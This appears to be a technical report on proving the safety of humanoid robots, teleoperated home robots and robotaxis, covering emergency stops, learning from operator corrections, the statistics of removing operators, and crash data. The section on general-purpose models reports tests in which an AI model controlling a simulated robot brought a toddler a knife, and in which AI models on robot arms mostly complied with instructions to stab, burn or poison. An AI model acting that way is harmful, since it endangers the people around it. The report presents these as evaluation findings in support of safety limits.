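Cutting the power makes most wheeled robots safer, because their brakes engage and they stop. A two-legged robot has to move its joints constantly to stay upright, so without power it falls. A rigid object 1.75 metres tall that starts to topple from a two-degree lean hits the floor in about 1.6 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). A humanoid robot would probably buckle at the knees instead, but it could still injure anyone beside it.

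ISO, the international standards body, is developing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, now at the committee draft stage. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots.

The draft's scope has large gaps. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid on a hospital ward. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. A humanoid could therefore come under the standard only when it starts to choose its own path, although it would fall just as hard under teleoperation. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular workplaces.

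A safe state for a humanoid could mean at least three things:

| State | What the robot needs | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Power, working joints and balance software for as long as it stands | A second failure makes it fall |
| Sitting or kneeling | Power and control until it is down | It may trap someone on the way down, or trip them afterwards |
| Lying down after a controlled fall | Some control at the start of the fall | It may land on someone or drop its load |

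Sitting or kneeling is usually the best choice because the robot can then lose power without falling far. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. This is a sensible design, but the evidence so far is a company description and a promotional video. Sitting down when a person approaches also does not show that the robot could sit down after a knee motor fails.

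Melonee Wise, Agility's chief product officer, told a 2025 trade show that no humanoids could safely share a space with people and that the industry did not have even a basic emergency stop button for them (Tech Briefs, 2025). An IEEE study group has called for measures of stability and standards for how robots respond to a fall. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the group's leader expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would mean between spring 2027 and autumn 2028.

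### What an emergency stop can still do

An emergency stop button helps when someone close to the robot sees the danger in time to press it. For example, a nurse could stop a robot that is slowly pushing a bed into a wall. The button is much less useful against a sudden collision, and nobody is assigned to stand near an unattended robot to press it.

The emergency stop also has to suit the machine. Some cut the power at once, while others bring the machine to a controlled stop first. A humanoid generally needs the second kind, with its arms stopping first so that it does not keep squeezing someone while it sits down.

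A remote stop command has further to travel, needs a working data link, and depends on someone deciding to send it. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, by which time the car had been dragging the pedestrian for up to 3 seconds. If one of them had then taken 2.7 seconds to react, the average takeover time for drivers, the command would have arrived about a second before the car stopped by itself.

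Remote commands are more useful once a robot has stopped. In San Francisco, rescuers asked the remote staff to immobilise the robotaxi so they could free the woman safely. A company can also withdraw a whole fleet remotely after it discovers a dangerous fault, if the robots have somewhere safe to go.

In Austin, the emergency crews needed to move the robotaxi rather than stop it, because it was in their way until a police officer drove it off. People at the scene need some way to move an unattended robot, such as a release that lets two nurses push it aside. Designers have to protect this release from misuse without making it too slow to use in an emergency.

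### Testing the chain

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how the robot responds. Testers can freeze a camera image, make a distance sensor drift, crash the main computer halfway through a turn or disable one brake. For each fault, they should record how long detection takes, which fallback the robot chooses, where it stops, and whether it stays there. They should also combine faults, such as a low battery and a blocked corridor. In a Simplex design, they also need to inject faults into the safety controller and decision module, because the original design does not protect against faults in either.

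These tests would still miss functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken, so testers also need difficult scenes, such as a dummy trapped under the vehicle with only its legs visible to a side camera, or an ambulance approaching from behind a parked lorry.

The company should report the share of failures its failure detector catches in time and the share of false alarms, separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It should also estimate how many alarms will be real at the failure rate it expects in service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes setting a monitor's thresholds through tests and its safety limits through formal proofs. Under that approach, the company would need to test the thresholds again for a new set of tasks, even if the proofs still held.

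Every fallback needs its own tests from the worst starting points. A wheeled robot might have to stop on a ramp with a full load, and a humanoid might have to sit down mid-step while carrying a box. Testers should also force the robot into the wrong fallback, for example by making a car pull over with a test dummy already under it, and measure how far the robot travels before another check stops it.

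## How does learning from operators affect the safety evidence?

Many robots now learn to work alone by imitating the people who teleoperate them. When an operator corrects such a robot, the correction can become training data for the next version of its software. A few corrections can improve a robot a lot, but they complicate the safety evidence because tests of one version may not apply to the next, and the operator who supplies the corrections is also preventing accidents.

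### From demonstrations to a controller

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce what a person did in similar situations. Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, describes a repeating process of collecting data by teleoperation, preparing the data, training a neural network and evaluating it. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a system for folding clothes, adds corrections from a supervisor. Together, the steps are:

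1. An operator teleoperates the robot through the task many times, while software records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands.
2. Engineers check and label the recordings, then train a network to predict the operator's command from the images and joint positions.
3. The robot performs the task by itself while the operator supervises.
4. If the robot goes wrong, the operator takes full control and guides it back to a point from which it can continue. The software records this correction.
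5. Engineers retrain the network on all the data collected so far, test it and return to step 3.

The corrections are necessary because skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from them. Suppose a robot arm is putting a medicine box on a shelf and drifts a centimetre to the left. The camera image now differs slightly from those in the recordings, so the network's next command is less reliable and the arm may drift further. *DexPIE* (2026) notes that controllers trained only on expert demonstrations often fail to recover from errors that build up during a task.

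A simple model shows how quickly this gets worse in longer tasks. Suppose a task takes T commands, and each command has a small chance ε of taking the robot outside the situations in its training data. If the robot cannot get back, the chance that it is already outside at command t is about εt. Adding these chances up gives the average number of commands it spends outside:

ε + 2ε + … + Tε ≈ εT²/2

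If the robot could always recover at once, the number would be εT. A 20-second task at ten commands a second has T = 200. With ε = 0.1%, the robot spends about 20 commands outside if it cannot recover and 0.2 if it always recovers at once. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the first number but doubles the second.

### DAgger and its variants

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects training data from the situations the learner itself gets into. In its original form, the controller runs, an expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken, and engineers add these labels to the training data. This is awkward on a real robot because the robot may keep making its mistake while the expert labels it, and people find it hard to give good joystick commands to a machine that isn't responding to them.

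Later variants let the expert take over. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a supervisor decides when to take over in HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is. HG-DAgger therefore depends on an attentive supervisor, and ThriftyDAgger on software that detects when help is needed. Both can fail, as supervised cars and remotely assisted robotaxis have shown. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learned program to determine when to intervene and what correction to make, with human takeover only as a backstop.

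### How much do corrections help?

*FlowDAgger* (2026) tested this approach on eight tasks with two real robot platforms. The researchers collected between five and 20 episodes with corrections for each task and measured success over 30 attempts. Four of the tasks show how much the benefit varied:

| Task | Episodes with corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a toolbox | 10 | 13% | 80% |
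| Stacking glassware | 5 | 26% | 76% |
| Picking up a block | 5 | 73% | 90% |
| Inserting a plug | 20 | 60% | 72% |

Plug insertion improved least of these four despite having the most corrections, so the number of corrections is a poor guide to how good a robot has become. A robot that succeeds in 80% of 30 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The gains are impressive for so little data, but a robot that fails the toolbox task one time in five still needs someone nearby.

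*Recova* (2026) reports a similar improvement on four tabletop tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box. Training with DAgger raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. *π*0.6* (2025) combined human interventions with reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and receives feedback on the results. Its tasks were making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The method roughly halved the number of failures and more than doubled the work rate on some of the harder tasks. People still had to judge the results, step in and reset the scene between attempts.

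### The operator as safeguard and teacher

When an operator is both preventing accidents and collecting data, the two goals can conflict. Taking over early is safest, but taking over later may teach the robot more. If the operator takes control as soon as a tray begins to tilt, the robot gets no example of how to recover from a steeper tilt. A company should therefore decide when operators step in based on the risk to people, and collect examples of worse situations in settings where nobody can get hurt.

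If the operator misses a mistake, nobody prevents the harm or corrects the robot, and the mistake may enter the training data as behaviour to imitate. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) taught a robot to fold a box and hang up a jacket. Average progress through the tasks was 79.8% when the training data included whole corrected attempts and 69.8% when it included only the corrections. But keeping whole attempts means someone has to check for missed mistakes in the parts where the operator did nothing.

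Operators' corrections can also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections of humanoids as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to teleoperate. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot's hand jump. *BEE* (2026) found that corrections were consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others. Its method kept the robot close to the corrections only where they were consistent, and succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

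Removing the operator also removes the corrections the robot learns from. If a hospital replaces its lift buttons a month later, the robot may repeatedly fail to use the new ones, with no one to show it what to do.

### How long does a test result stay valid?

Retraining can change a robot's behaviour in situations the new data did not cover. Boston Dynamics trains one network on data from all its tasks, so extra examples of one task could affect how the robot performs another. *FlowDAgger* leaves the original model unchanged, which should make the old behaviour easier to restore. But the corrected robot still moves differently from the one engineers tested.

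After retraining, brake tests remain valid if the hardware, load and top speed stay the same, and so does the proof for a Simplex design's safety controller. Success rates, stopping places and responses to people need new tests if they depend on the learned controller. A failure detector's alarm threshold also needs recalibrating, because it was based on the old controller's behaviour. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) similarly proposes testing revised skills before a robot uses them.

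Repeating the same tests after each round helps find skills that have got worse, but it can make the robot look better overall than it is. At Boston Dynamics, evaluation results guide which data to collect next. If a robot fails to open a certain drawer and operators then demonstrate how to open it, the robot's next success with that drawer is weak evidence that it can open others. The company needs a second set of test scenes that it never uses to choose training data.

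The safety evidence also needs to include which software version produced each result. A fleet might complete 50,000 deliveries in a year, but if the company retrained the robots every week, the current version would have completed only about 1,000 of them.

### Why do interventions become rarer?

The intervention rate is the number of interventions per task, hour or kilometre. *DeMaVLA* treats it as a practical sign of whether the robot needs more training data, since a better robot needs less help. That is reasonable during training, when an attentive expert is watching the robot. The rate is much weaker as safety evidence, because it also depends on how difficult the work is and how many mistakes the operator notices.

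Suppose hospital robots make 1,000 deliveries a month. On busy wards, 30% of the deliveries run into a problem that needs a person, compared with 5% in quiet corridors. At first, 200 deliveries go to busy wards and the operator catches 90% of the problems. Later, the number of interventions falls from 90 to 50 a month, which could happen in any of these ways:

| Situation | Deliveries to busy wards | Problems | Interventions | Missed problems |
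|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The robot has improved | 200 | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| The work has become easier | 22 | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| The operator has become less attentive | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The intervention log looks the same in the last three rows, but in one of them an inattentive operator misses about eight times as many problems as in the other two. If the work has only become easier, the problems will return when the robots go back to the busy wards. To tell these cases apart, the company can test each version on the same set of tasks, report results from busy wards separately, and stage some failures to see how many the operator catches.

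*Recova* illustrates that a low takeover rate may prove little. Over four rounds of training on drawing a mahjong tile, human takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes to none of seven. Seven episodes are too few to rule out that the robot still needs help in 30% of episodes. The robot also completed only six of the last seven by itself, so one ended some other way without a takeover. The count excludes episodes that the operator discarded, which could matter if operators tend to discard the messiest ones.

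The rate can also stay level while a robot improves. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), success rose over successive rounds, while human steering fell on some tasks and stayed about the same on others. *Pixel-UMI* suggests one possible reason: each round of training let the robot get further into the task, where it met new problems that needed correcting.

### Humanoids at home

Companies are now bringing this combination of autonomy and remote operation into people's homes. The San Francisco startup Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for cleaning by humanoid robots, in a pilot that CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes as open to 1,000 households. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that a person at a central location operates each robot and decides when to let it do a task on its own. The robot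 therefore moves between direct teleoperation and supervised autonomy during a single visit.

1X is selling a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. It will not be fully autonomous at first, and operators will control it remotely (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). 1X plans to enter homes early with remote operators as a backup, collect data there and increase the robot's autonomy over time (钟, 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*). 钟 also cites a *Wired* report that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of NEO's movements in a demonstration video.

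Tau openly says that a person operates its robots, which is more useful to a customer than a video that leaves this unclear. But a spotless kitchen could still be due to the operator's skill rather than the robot's controller. Judging the robot's own ability would also require knowing what share of each visit it spends under remote control, how many times an operator takes over, and why.

A competitor, Figure, is trying to show that its robots can work without an operator or new training in each home. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video of a robot working in 30 rented homes. This is better evidence than a clip from one kitchen, because Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that developers rarely demonstrate household robots on new objects and in new places. But the rented homes may lack the children, pets and clutter found in customers' homes.

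The remote operator's stop command is also less dependable on a humanoid. Roboticists often have the robot go back to a neutral standing position rather than cutting its power, but Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) explains that even this can be risky if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people. The institute's researchers worked with Siemens on a monitor that warns the operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely, which would be much more useful before the robot picks up a pan of hot water than afterwards.

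Remote operators also reduce privacy. An operator who can see well enough to avoid a toddler can also see the letters on the table and the medicines by the bed. Blurring people's faces would probably do little harm to safety, but blurring their whole bodies could hide a hand near a closing drawer. Continuous supervision is more intrusive than occasional remote assistance.

Using the video for training extends the loss of privacy beyond the visit, because more people may see the recordings and a company cannot easily remove one family's data from a trained network. Reviewing random samples for missed hazards also reduces privacy. Customers should be able to keep their recordings out of training without losing live supervision, and to see when a person is connected.

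### HomeBody and the general-purpose model

A robot may need fewer demonstrations if a general-purpose AI model decides what to do and uses skills the robot already has. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Stanford and Caltech with a Unitree G1 humanoid and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Many humanoids have three layers: a general model that interprets the request, a learned controller that turns its decisions into commands, and a low-level controller that coordinates the joints. HomeBody replaces the middle layer with a library of skills for walking to a place, picking up and putting down objects, and opening drawers.

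The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, recording video, depth images and laser scans. Astra used these to build a simulated copy of the room, so its plans could account for objects out of view. It then chose one skill at a time and received the result, so it could change its plan if a skill failed. In one demonstration, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw away cartons. In the other, a person asked for their medicine, and the robot fetched it from a drawer it had seen earlier. Neither task needed training data from that kitchen.

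The skills themselves may still come from teleoperation. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the researchers trained the skill for picking up and placing objects on their own teleoperation data. The approach reduces the need for demonstrations of whole tasks, but not necessarily of the individual movements.

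Two demonstrations in one kitchen cannot show how often HomeBody succeeds, what it does when it fails or how it behaves when someone walks into its path. Testing each skill separately would not be enough either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that retrieving a skill does not guarantee that the conditions it needs are present. A skill for placing a carton may work perfectly in tests and still knock over a glass that was not there during testing. Even five skills allow almost ten million sequences of ten calls, so testers can try only a small fraction.

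Results from a simulated G1 suggest that physical skill remains a serious limit. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had general models control the robot directly, after five practice attempts at each task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they got no laundry into the washing machine. HomeBody's ready-made skills should help here, so these figures do not estimate its success rate.

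The general model's judgement also needs testing on the robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on the same everyday situations as text and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not a rate to expect in real homes. But it shows that a good result in a text test is poor evidence of how the same model will behave when it controls a robot.

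A company also cannot rely on the model to refuse dangerous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a test of three AI models on real robot arms, in which 300 hazardous trials produced 22 explicit safety refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Limits on force, speed and access to dangerous objects therefore have to work regardless of the model's output.

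HomeBody's design lets engineers swap one general model for another without retraining the skills. But the new model may choose different skills or use them in a different order, so the robot needs new tests even if its hardware and skill library haven't changed.

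## How much evidence is needed before the operator is removed?

The amount of evidence needed depends on how rare the harm has to be and on whether an operator was preventing it while the company collected the evidence. Showing that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without such a failure, and those hours count in full only if no operator was there to step in. Waymo's robotaxis have the longest record without a driver, which is long enough to show that they injure people less often than human drivers do in the same cities, but not yet long enough to show that they kill people less often.

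### The rule of three

Suppose that a robot has λ dangerous failures per hour on average, and that the failures occur independently. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

This probability falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n hours would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

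*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before a car went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

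A large fleet of robots collects hours much faster. If 1,000 hospital robots each work ten hours a day, they accumulate 10,000 hours a day and reach three million in 300 days. Any failure along the way lengthens the wait:

| Dangerous failures so far | Hours needed to show a rate below one per million | Days for this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 630 |

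The robots must also be much safer than the target requires to have a good chance of passing. A fleet with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 days without a failure, rising to 74% at a tenth of the permitted rate.

The rule works for attempts as well as hours, but it overestimates the possible failure rate when the numbers are very small. After eight successes in a row, it gives an upper bound of 38%, while the exact bound is 31%.

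The calculation assumes that each hour of operation is an independent test. But 1,000 robots running the same software in the same 20 hospitals repeatedly travel the same corridors, and a fault triggered when the clocks change could affect them all in one night. Hours spent charging should not count. Someone also has to notice the failures, because a robot could bruise a patient's ankle without recording the contact.

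### How supervision hides risk

Suppose that a robot makes e dangerous errors per million hours, meaning errors that would hurt someone if nobody intervened, and that operators catch a fraction c of them. The harm in the supervised record is e(1 − c). Without the operators it is e, so removing them multiplies the harm by

1 / (1 − c)

| Share of dangerous errors that operators catch | Increase in harm after their removal |
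|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

If the hospital fleet completes its 300 clean days with operators who catch 99% of the errors, its true rate could still be one harmful failure per million supervised hours. Without the operators, that rate would be 100 per million hours, or one failure a day for this fleet. The more errors operators catch, the cleaner the record looks and the less evidence it provides about how safe the robot would be without them.

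The multiplier applies only to harm from the robot's own errors. Operators also cause some accidents, for instance by swerving into an occupied lane, and removing the operators prevents those accidents. Suppose that in a million hours a robot makes 100 dangerous errors, operators catch all but one, and operators cause one accident themselves. The record then contains two harmful events. Without operators there would be 100, so removing them multiplies the harm by 50 instead of 100.

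A company can estimate c by staging failures, but small tests leave the estimate very uncertain. If operators catch 99 of 100 staged failures, the true share they miss could plausibly be from 0.03% to 5.4%, which puts the multiplier between about 18 and 4,000. Counting the errors directly, including those that operators corrected, is safer than counting the harm and multiplying.

Removing operators from a few robots first also limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. Ten robots working a combined 100 hours a day would have a harmful failure about once every 100 days, even at a rate of 100 per million hours. 300 days without a harmful failure could rule out a rate that high. Confirming the original target would require three million hours, which would take ten robots 82 years.

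### Replaying interventions in simulation

Most interventions prevent nothing serious. Only two of the 183 takeovers from Vay's trainee remote drivers, for example, prevented likely damage to the car. To find out which interventions mattered, engineers can replay them without the operator:

1. The robot saves its sensor data from before and after each intervention.
2. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, with the position and speed of everyone nearby.
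3. They delete the operator's action and let the robot's software continue.
4. Simulated people and vehicles react to what the robot now does.
5. The engineers repeat the run many times with small variations, and record how often it ends in a collision and how severe the collision is.

Suppose operators intervened 400 times in a million hours, and each case is replayed several times in simulation without the intervention. In 380 cases, nothing happens. In the other 20, the robot hits someone in a quarter of the runs on average, so the interventions prevented about five collisions. If one real collision also happened despite the operators, the estimate without them is about six collisions per million hours, compared with one in the supervised record.

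The answer depends heavily on how the simulated people behave. A recorded pedestrian may have kept walking because the operator braked, and might have jumped back if the robot had kept coming. In Brettin and colleagues' simulations of lost data links, changing the model of the driver behind could raise the collision rate from 27% to 47%. This problem is worse when operators step in early, because the simulator then has to generate more of what follows.

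Replays can also overstate how well the robot's sensors work. Volvo's replay of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed perfect sensors. If the simulated robot continues past the point where the operator stopped the real one, the simulator has to generate new camera images, and a learned controller may handle these better or worse than real ones. Engineers can check for such errors by testing whether the simulator reproduces real collisions and close calls. They cannot replay a danger that neither the operator nor the robot noticed unless someone finds it in the video.

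A related method tests the software in reconstructions of crashes that people had. Waymo's *Safety Impact* describes a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about speeding, drunkenness and inattention, which cause many deaths. It doesn't cover mistakes that only a robot would make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

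### How often do driverless cars crash?

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent comparison. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, and starts from the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Companies had to report even slight contact, but people often don't call the police about a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read each description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported. That left 22% of 736 crashes.

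A crash rate could be calculated only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver from 2021 to 2024. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
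|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

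The overall difference is far too large to be chance. The last two intervals include 1, so these data alone cannot show an improvement for cyclists or in how often other cars hit Waymo's from behind. They also cannot show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, and the human rate in these areas would bring about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

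Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover more than five times the distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
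| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

There is now enough data to show a clear result for cyclists too, with nine injury crashes against an expected 65. Rear-end crashes fell least, by 48%. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and acknowledges that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

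### Which human drivers make a fair comparison?

Confidence intervals account only for chance, and the choice of benchmark can matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in the city would be about 64% instead of 90% if it were measured against the lower rate, with the same allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth, since people crash more on dense city streets, but much of the 90% depends on a statistical adjustment.

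The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Another criticism is that the average driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Average drivers are the right comparison for estimating whether robotaxis reduce injuries across a city. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi needs to know how the robotaxi compares with sober professional drivers, and Waymo says that no public data would allow that comparison.

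Comparing Waymo only with newer human-driven cars makes little difference to the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo took part in the study, so the study is not independent.

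Empty cars also lower the injury rate because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect across all companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers, and counting only occupied driverless cars closed about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deployed airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply because it suggests that most of the reduction in injury crashes comes from having fewer serious crashes.

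Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. However, this comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of crashes while turning across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. Waymo makes up 79% of even this wider sample, and Cruise, which no longer operates, makes up most of the rest. There is hardly any public evidence for other companies.

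Jang also found a weakness in the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the descriptions classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also used the descriptions to judge who hit whom, so their figure for running into the car ahead may be too favourable. Their overall crash rate depends less on the descriptions, although one that omits an injury or a police visit could make a crash look too minor to count.

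Waymo's remote assistants answered questions from these cars throughout, so the crash record is evidence for the safety of driving with remote assistance, not of fully unattended driving. If the assistants' answers also prevented some crashes, the record understates the risk of removing them, just as a record from supervised driving understates the risk of removing the driver. Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a school bus while children are boarding.

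### Do disengagements predict crashes?

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during a test, started by either the driver or the system. Companies and journalists have often used miles per disengagement to measure progress. Like the intervention rates that developers use in training, this figure depends on the route and the operator's attention, but it also depends on company policy. A company that tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure may report ten times as many disengagements as one that tells them to wait until a crash is likely, even though the first company is testing more safely.

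Pooling disengagements also gives a precautionary takeover near a parade the same weight as one that saves a cyclist. Counting only the takeovers that prevented a collision would be more useful, but that again requires replay to estimate what would have happened without them. Once the driver is gone, the company loses this measure when it most needs to know whether its estimate was right.

Disengagements can also distort crash counts. If a test driver grabs the wheel half a second before an impact, a company might claim that a person was driving. NHTSA prevents this by requiring a report if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Teoh and colleagues likewise counted a crash against the automated system if the driver had taken over only to avoid the crash.

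### What can near misses add?

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so counting them can give an earlier warning. Safety researchers call such measures leading indicators, and call counts of crashes and injuries lagging indicators. TRL, a British transport research company, recommends combining the two because no single measure is sufficient.

One common indicator is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. A car 10 metres behind another and gaining at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead.

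The European Commission presented a test of such indicators in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the test used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary drivers. Distance headway separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that an indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

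Those scores are good, but as with failure detectors for learned controllers, most warnings would be false because failures are so rare. A threshold consistent with a score of 0.883 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for every crash it caught. The task was also fairly easy, since the gap just before a crash is tiny almost by definition. Distinguishing crashes from near-crashes would be a harder test. The drivers were also people, whose habits may differ from a robot's.

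To forecast a robot's crash rate, a company would also need to know how many near misses correspond to one crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near-miss indicators are reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Drivers safely resolve many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, and researchers do not agree on a threshold for danger. Statistical methods can extrapolate crash rates from the closest near misses, but their assumptions about the rarest cases are hard to check.

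Hard braking can also be a misleading measure of a robot's safety, because a robot that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing, while one that never detects the child records no braking at all. The Cruise robotaxi sent its brake command only a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) tests hard braking as an indicator of which stretches of road are dangerous, and it may work well for that.

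Near-miss counts are therefore most useful for comparing successive versions of a robot on the same routes. If close passes in a hospital double after an update, the company should investigate before anyone gets hurt. The company would need its own thresholds for what counts as a close pass, because a robot and a visitor approaching each other in a corridor at a combined 2.4 metres per second are within 1.5 seconds of contact whenever they are less than 3.6 metres apart.

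### What happens to the evidence after an update or a move?

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that drawing conclusions from accident-free driving assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Software updates change the system. If the hospital company updates its robots' software every 30 days, each version runs for only 300,000 hours, and a clean month shows only that the rate is below ten per million hours, which is ten times the target.

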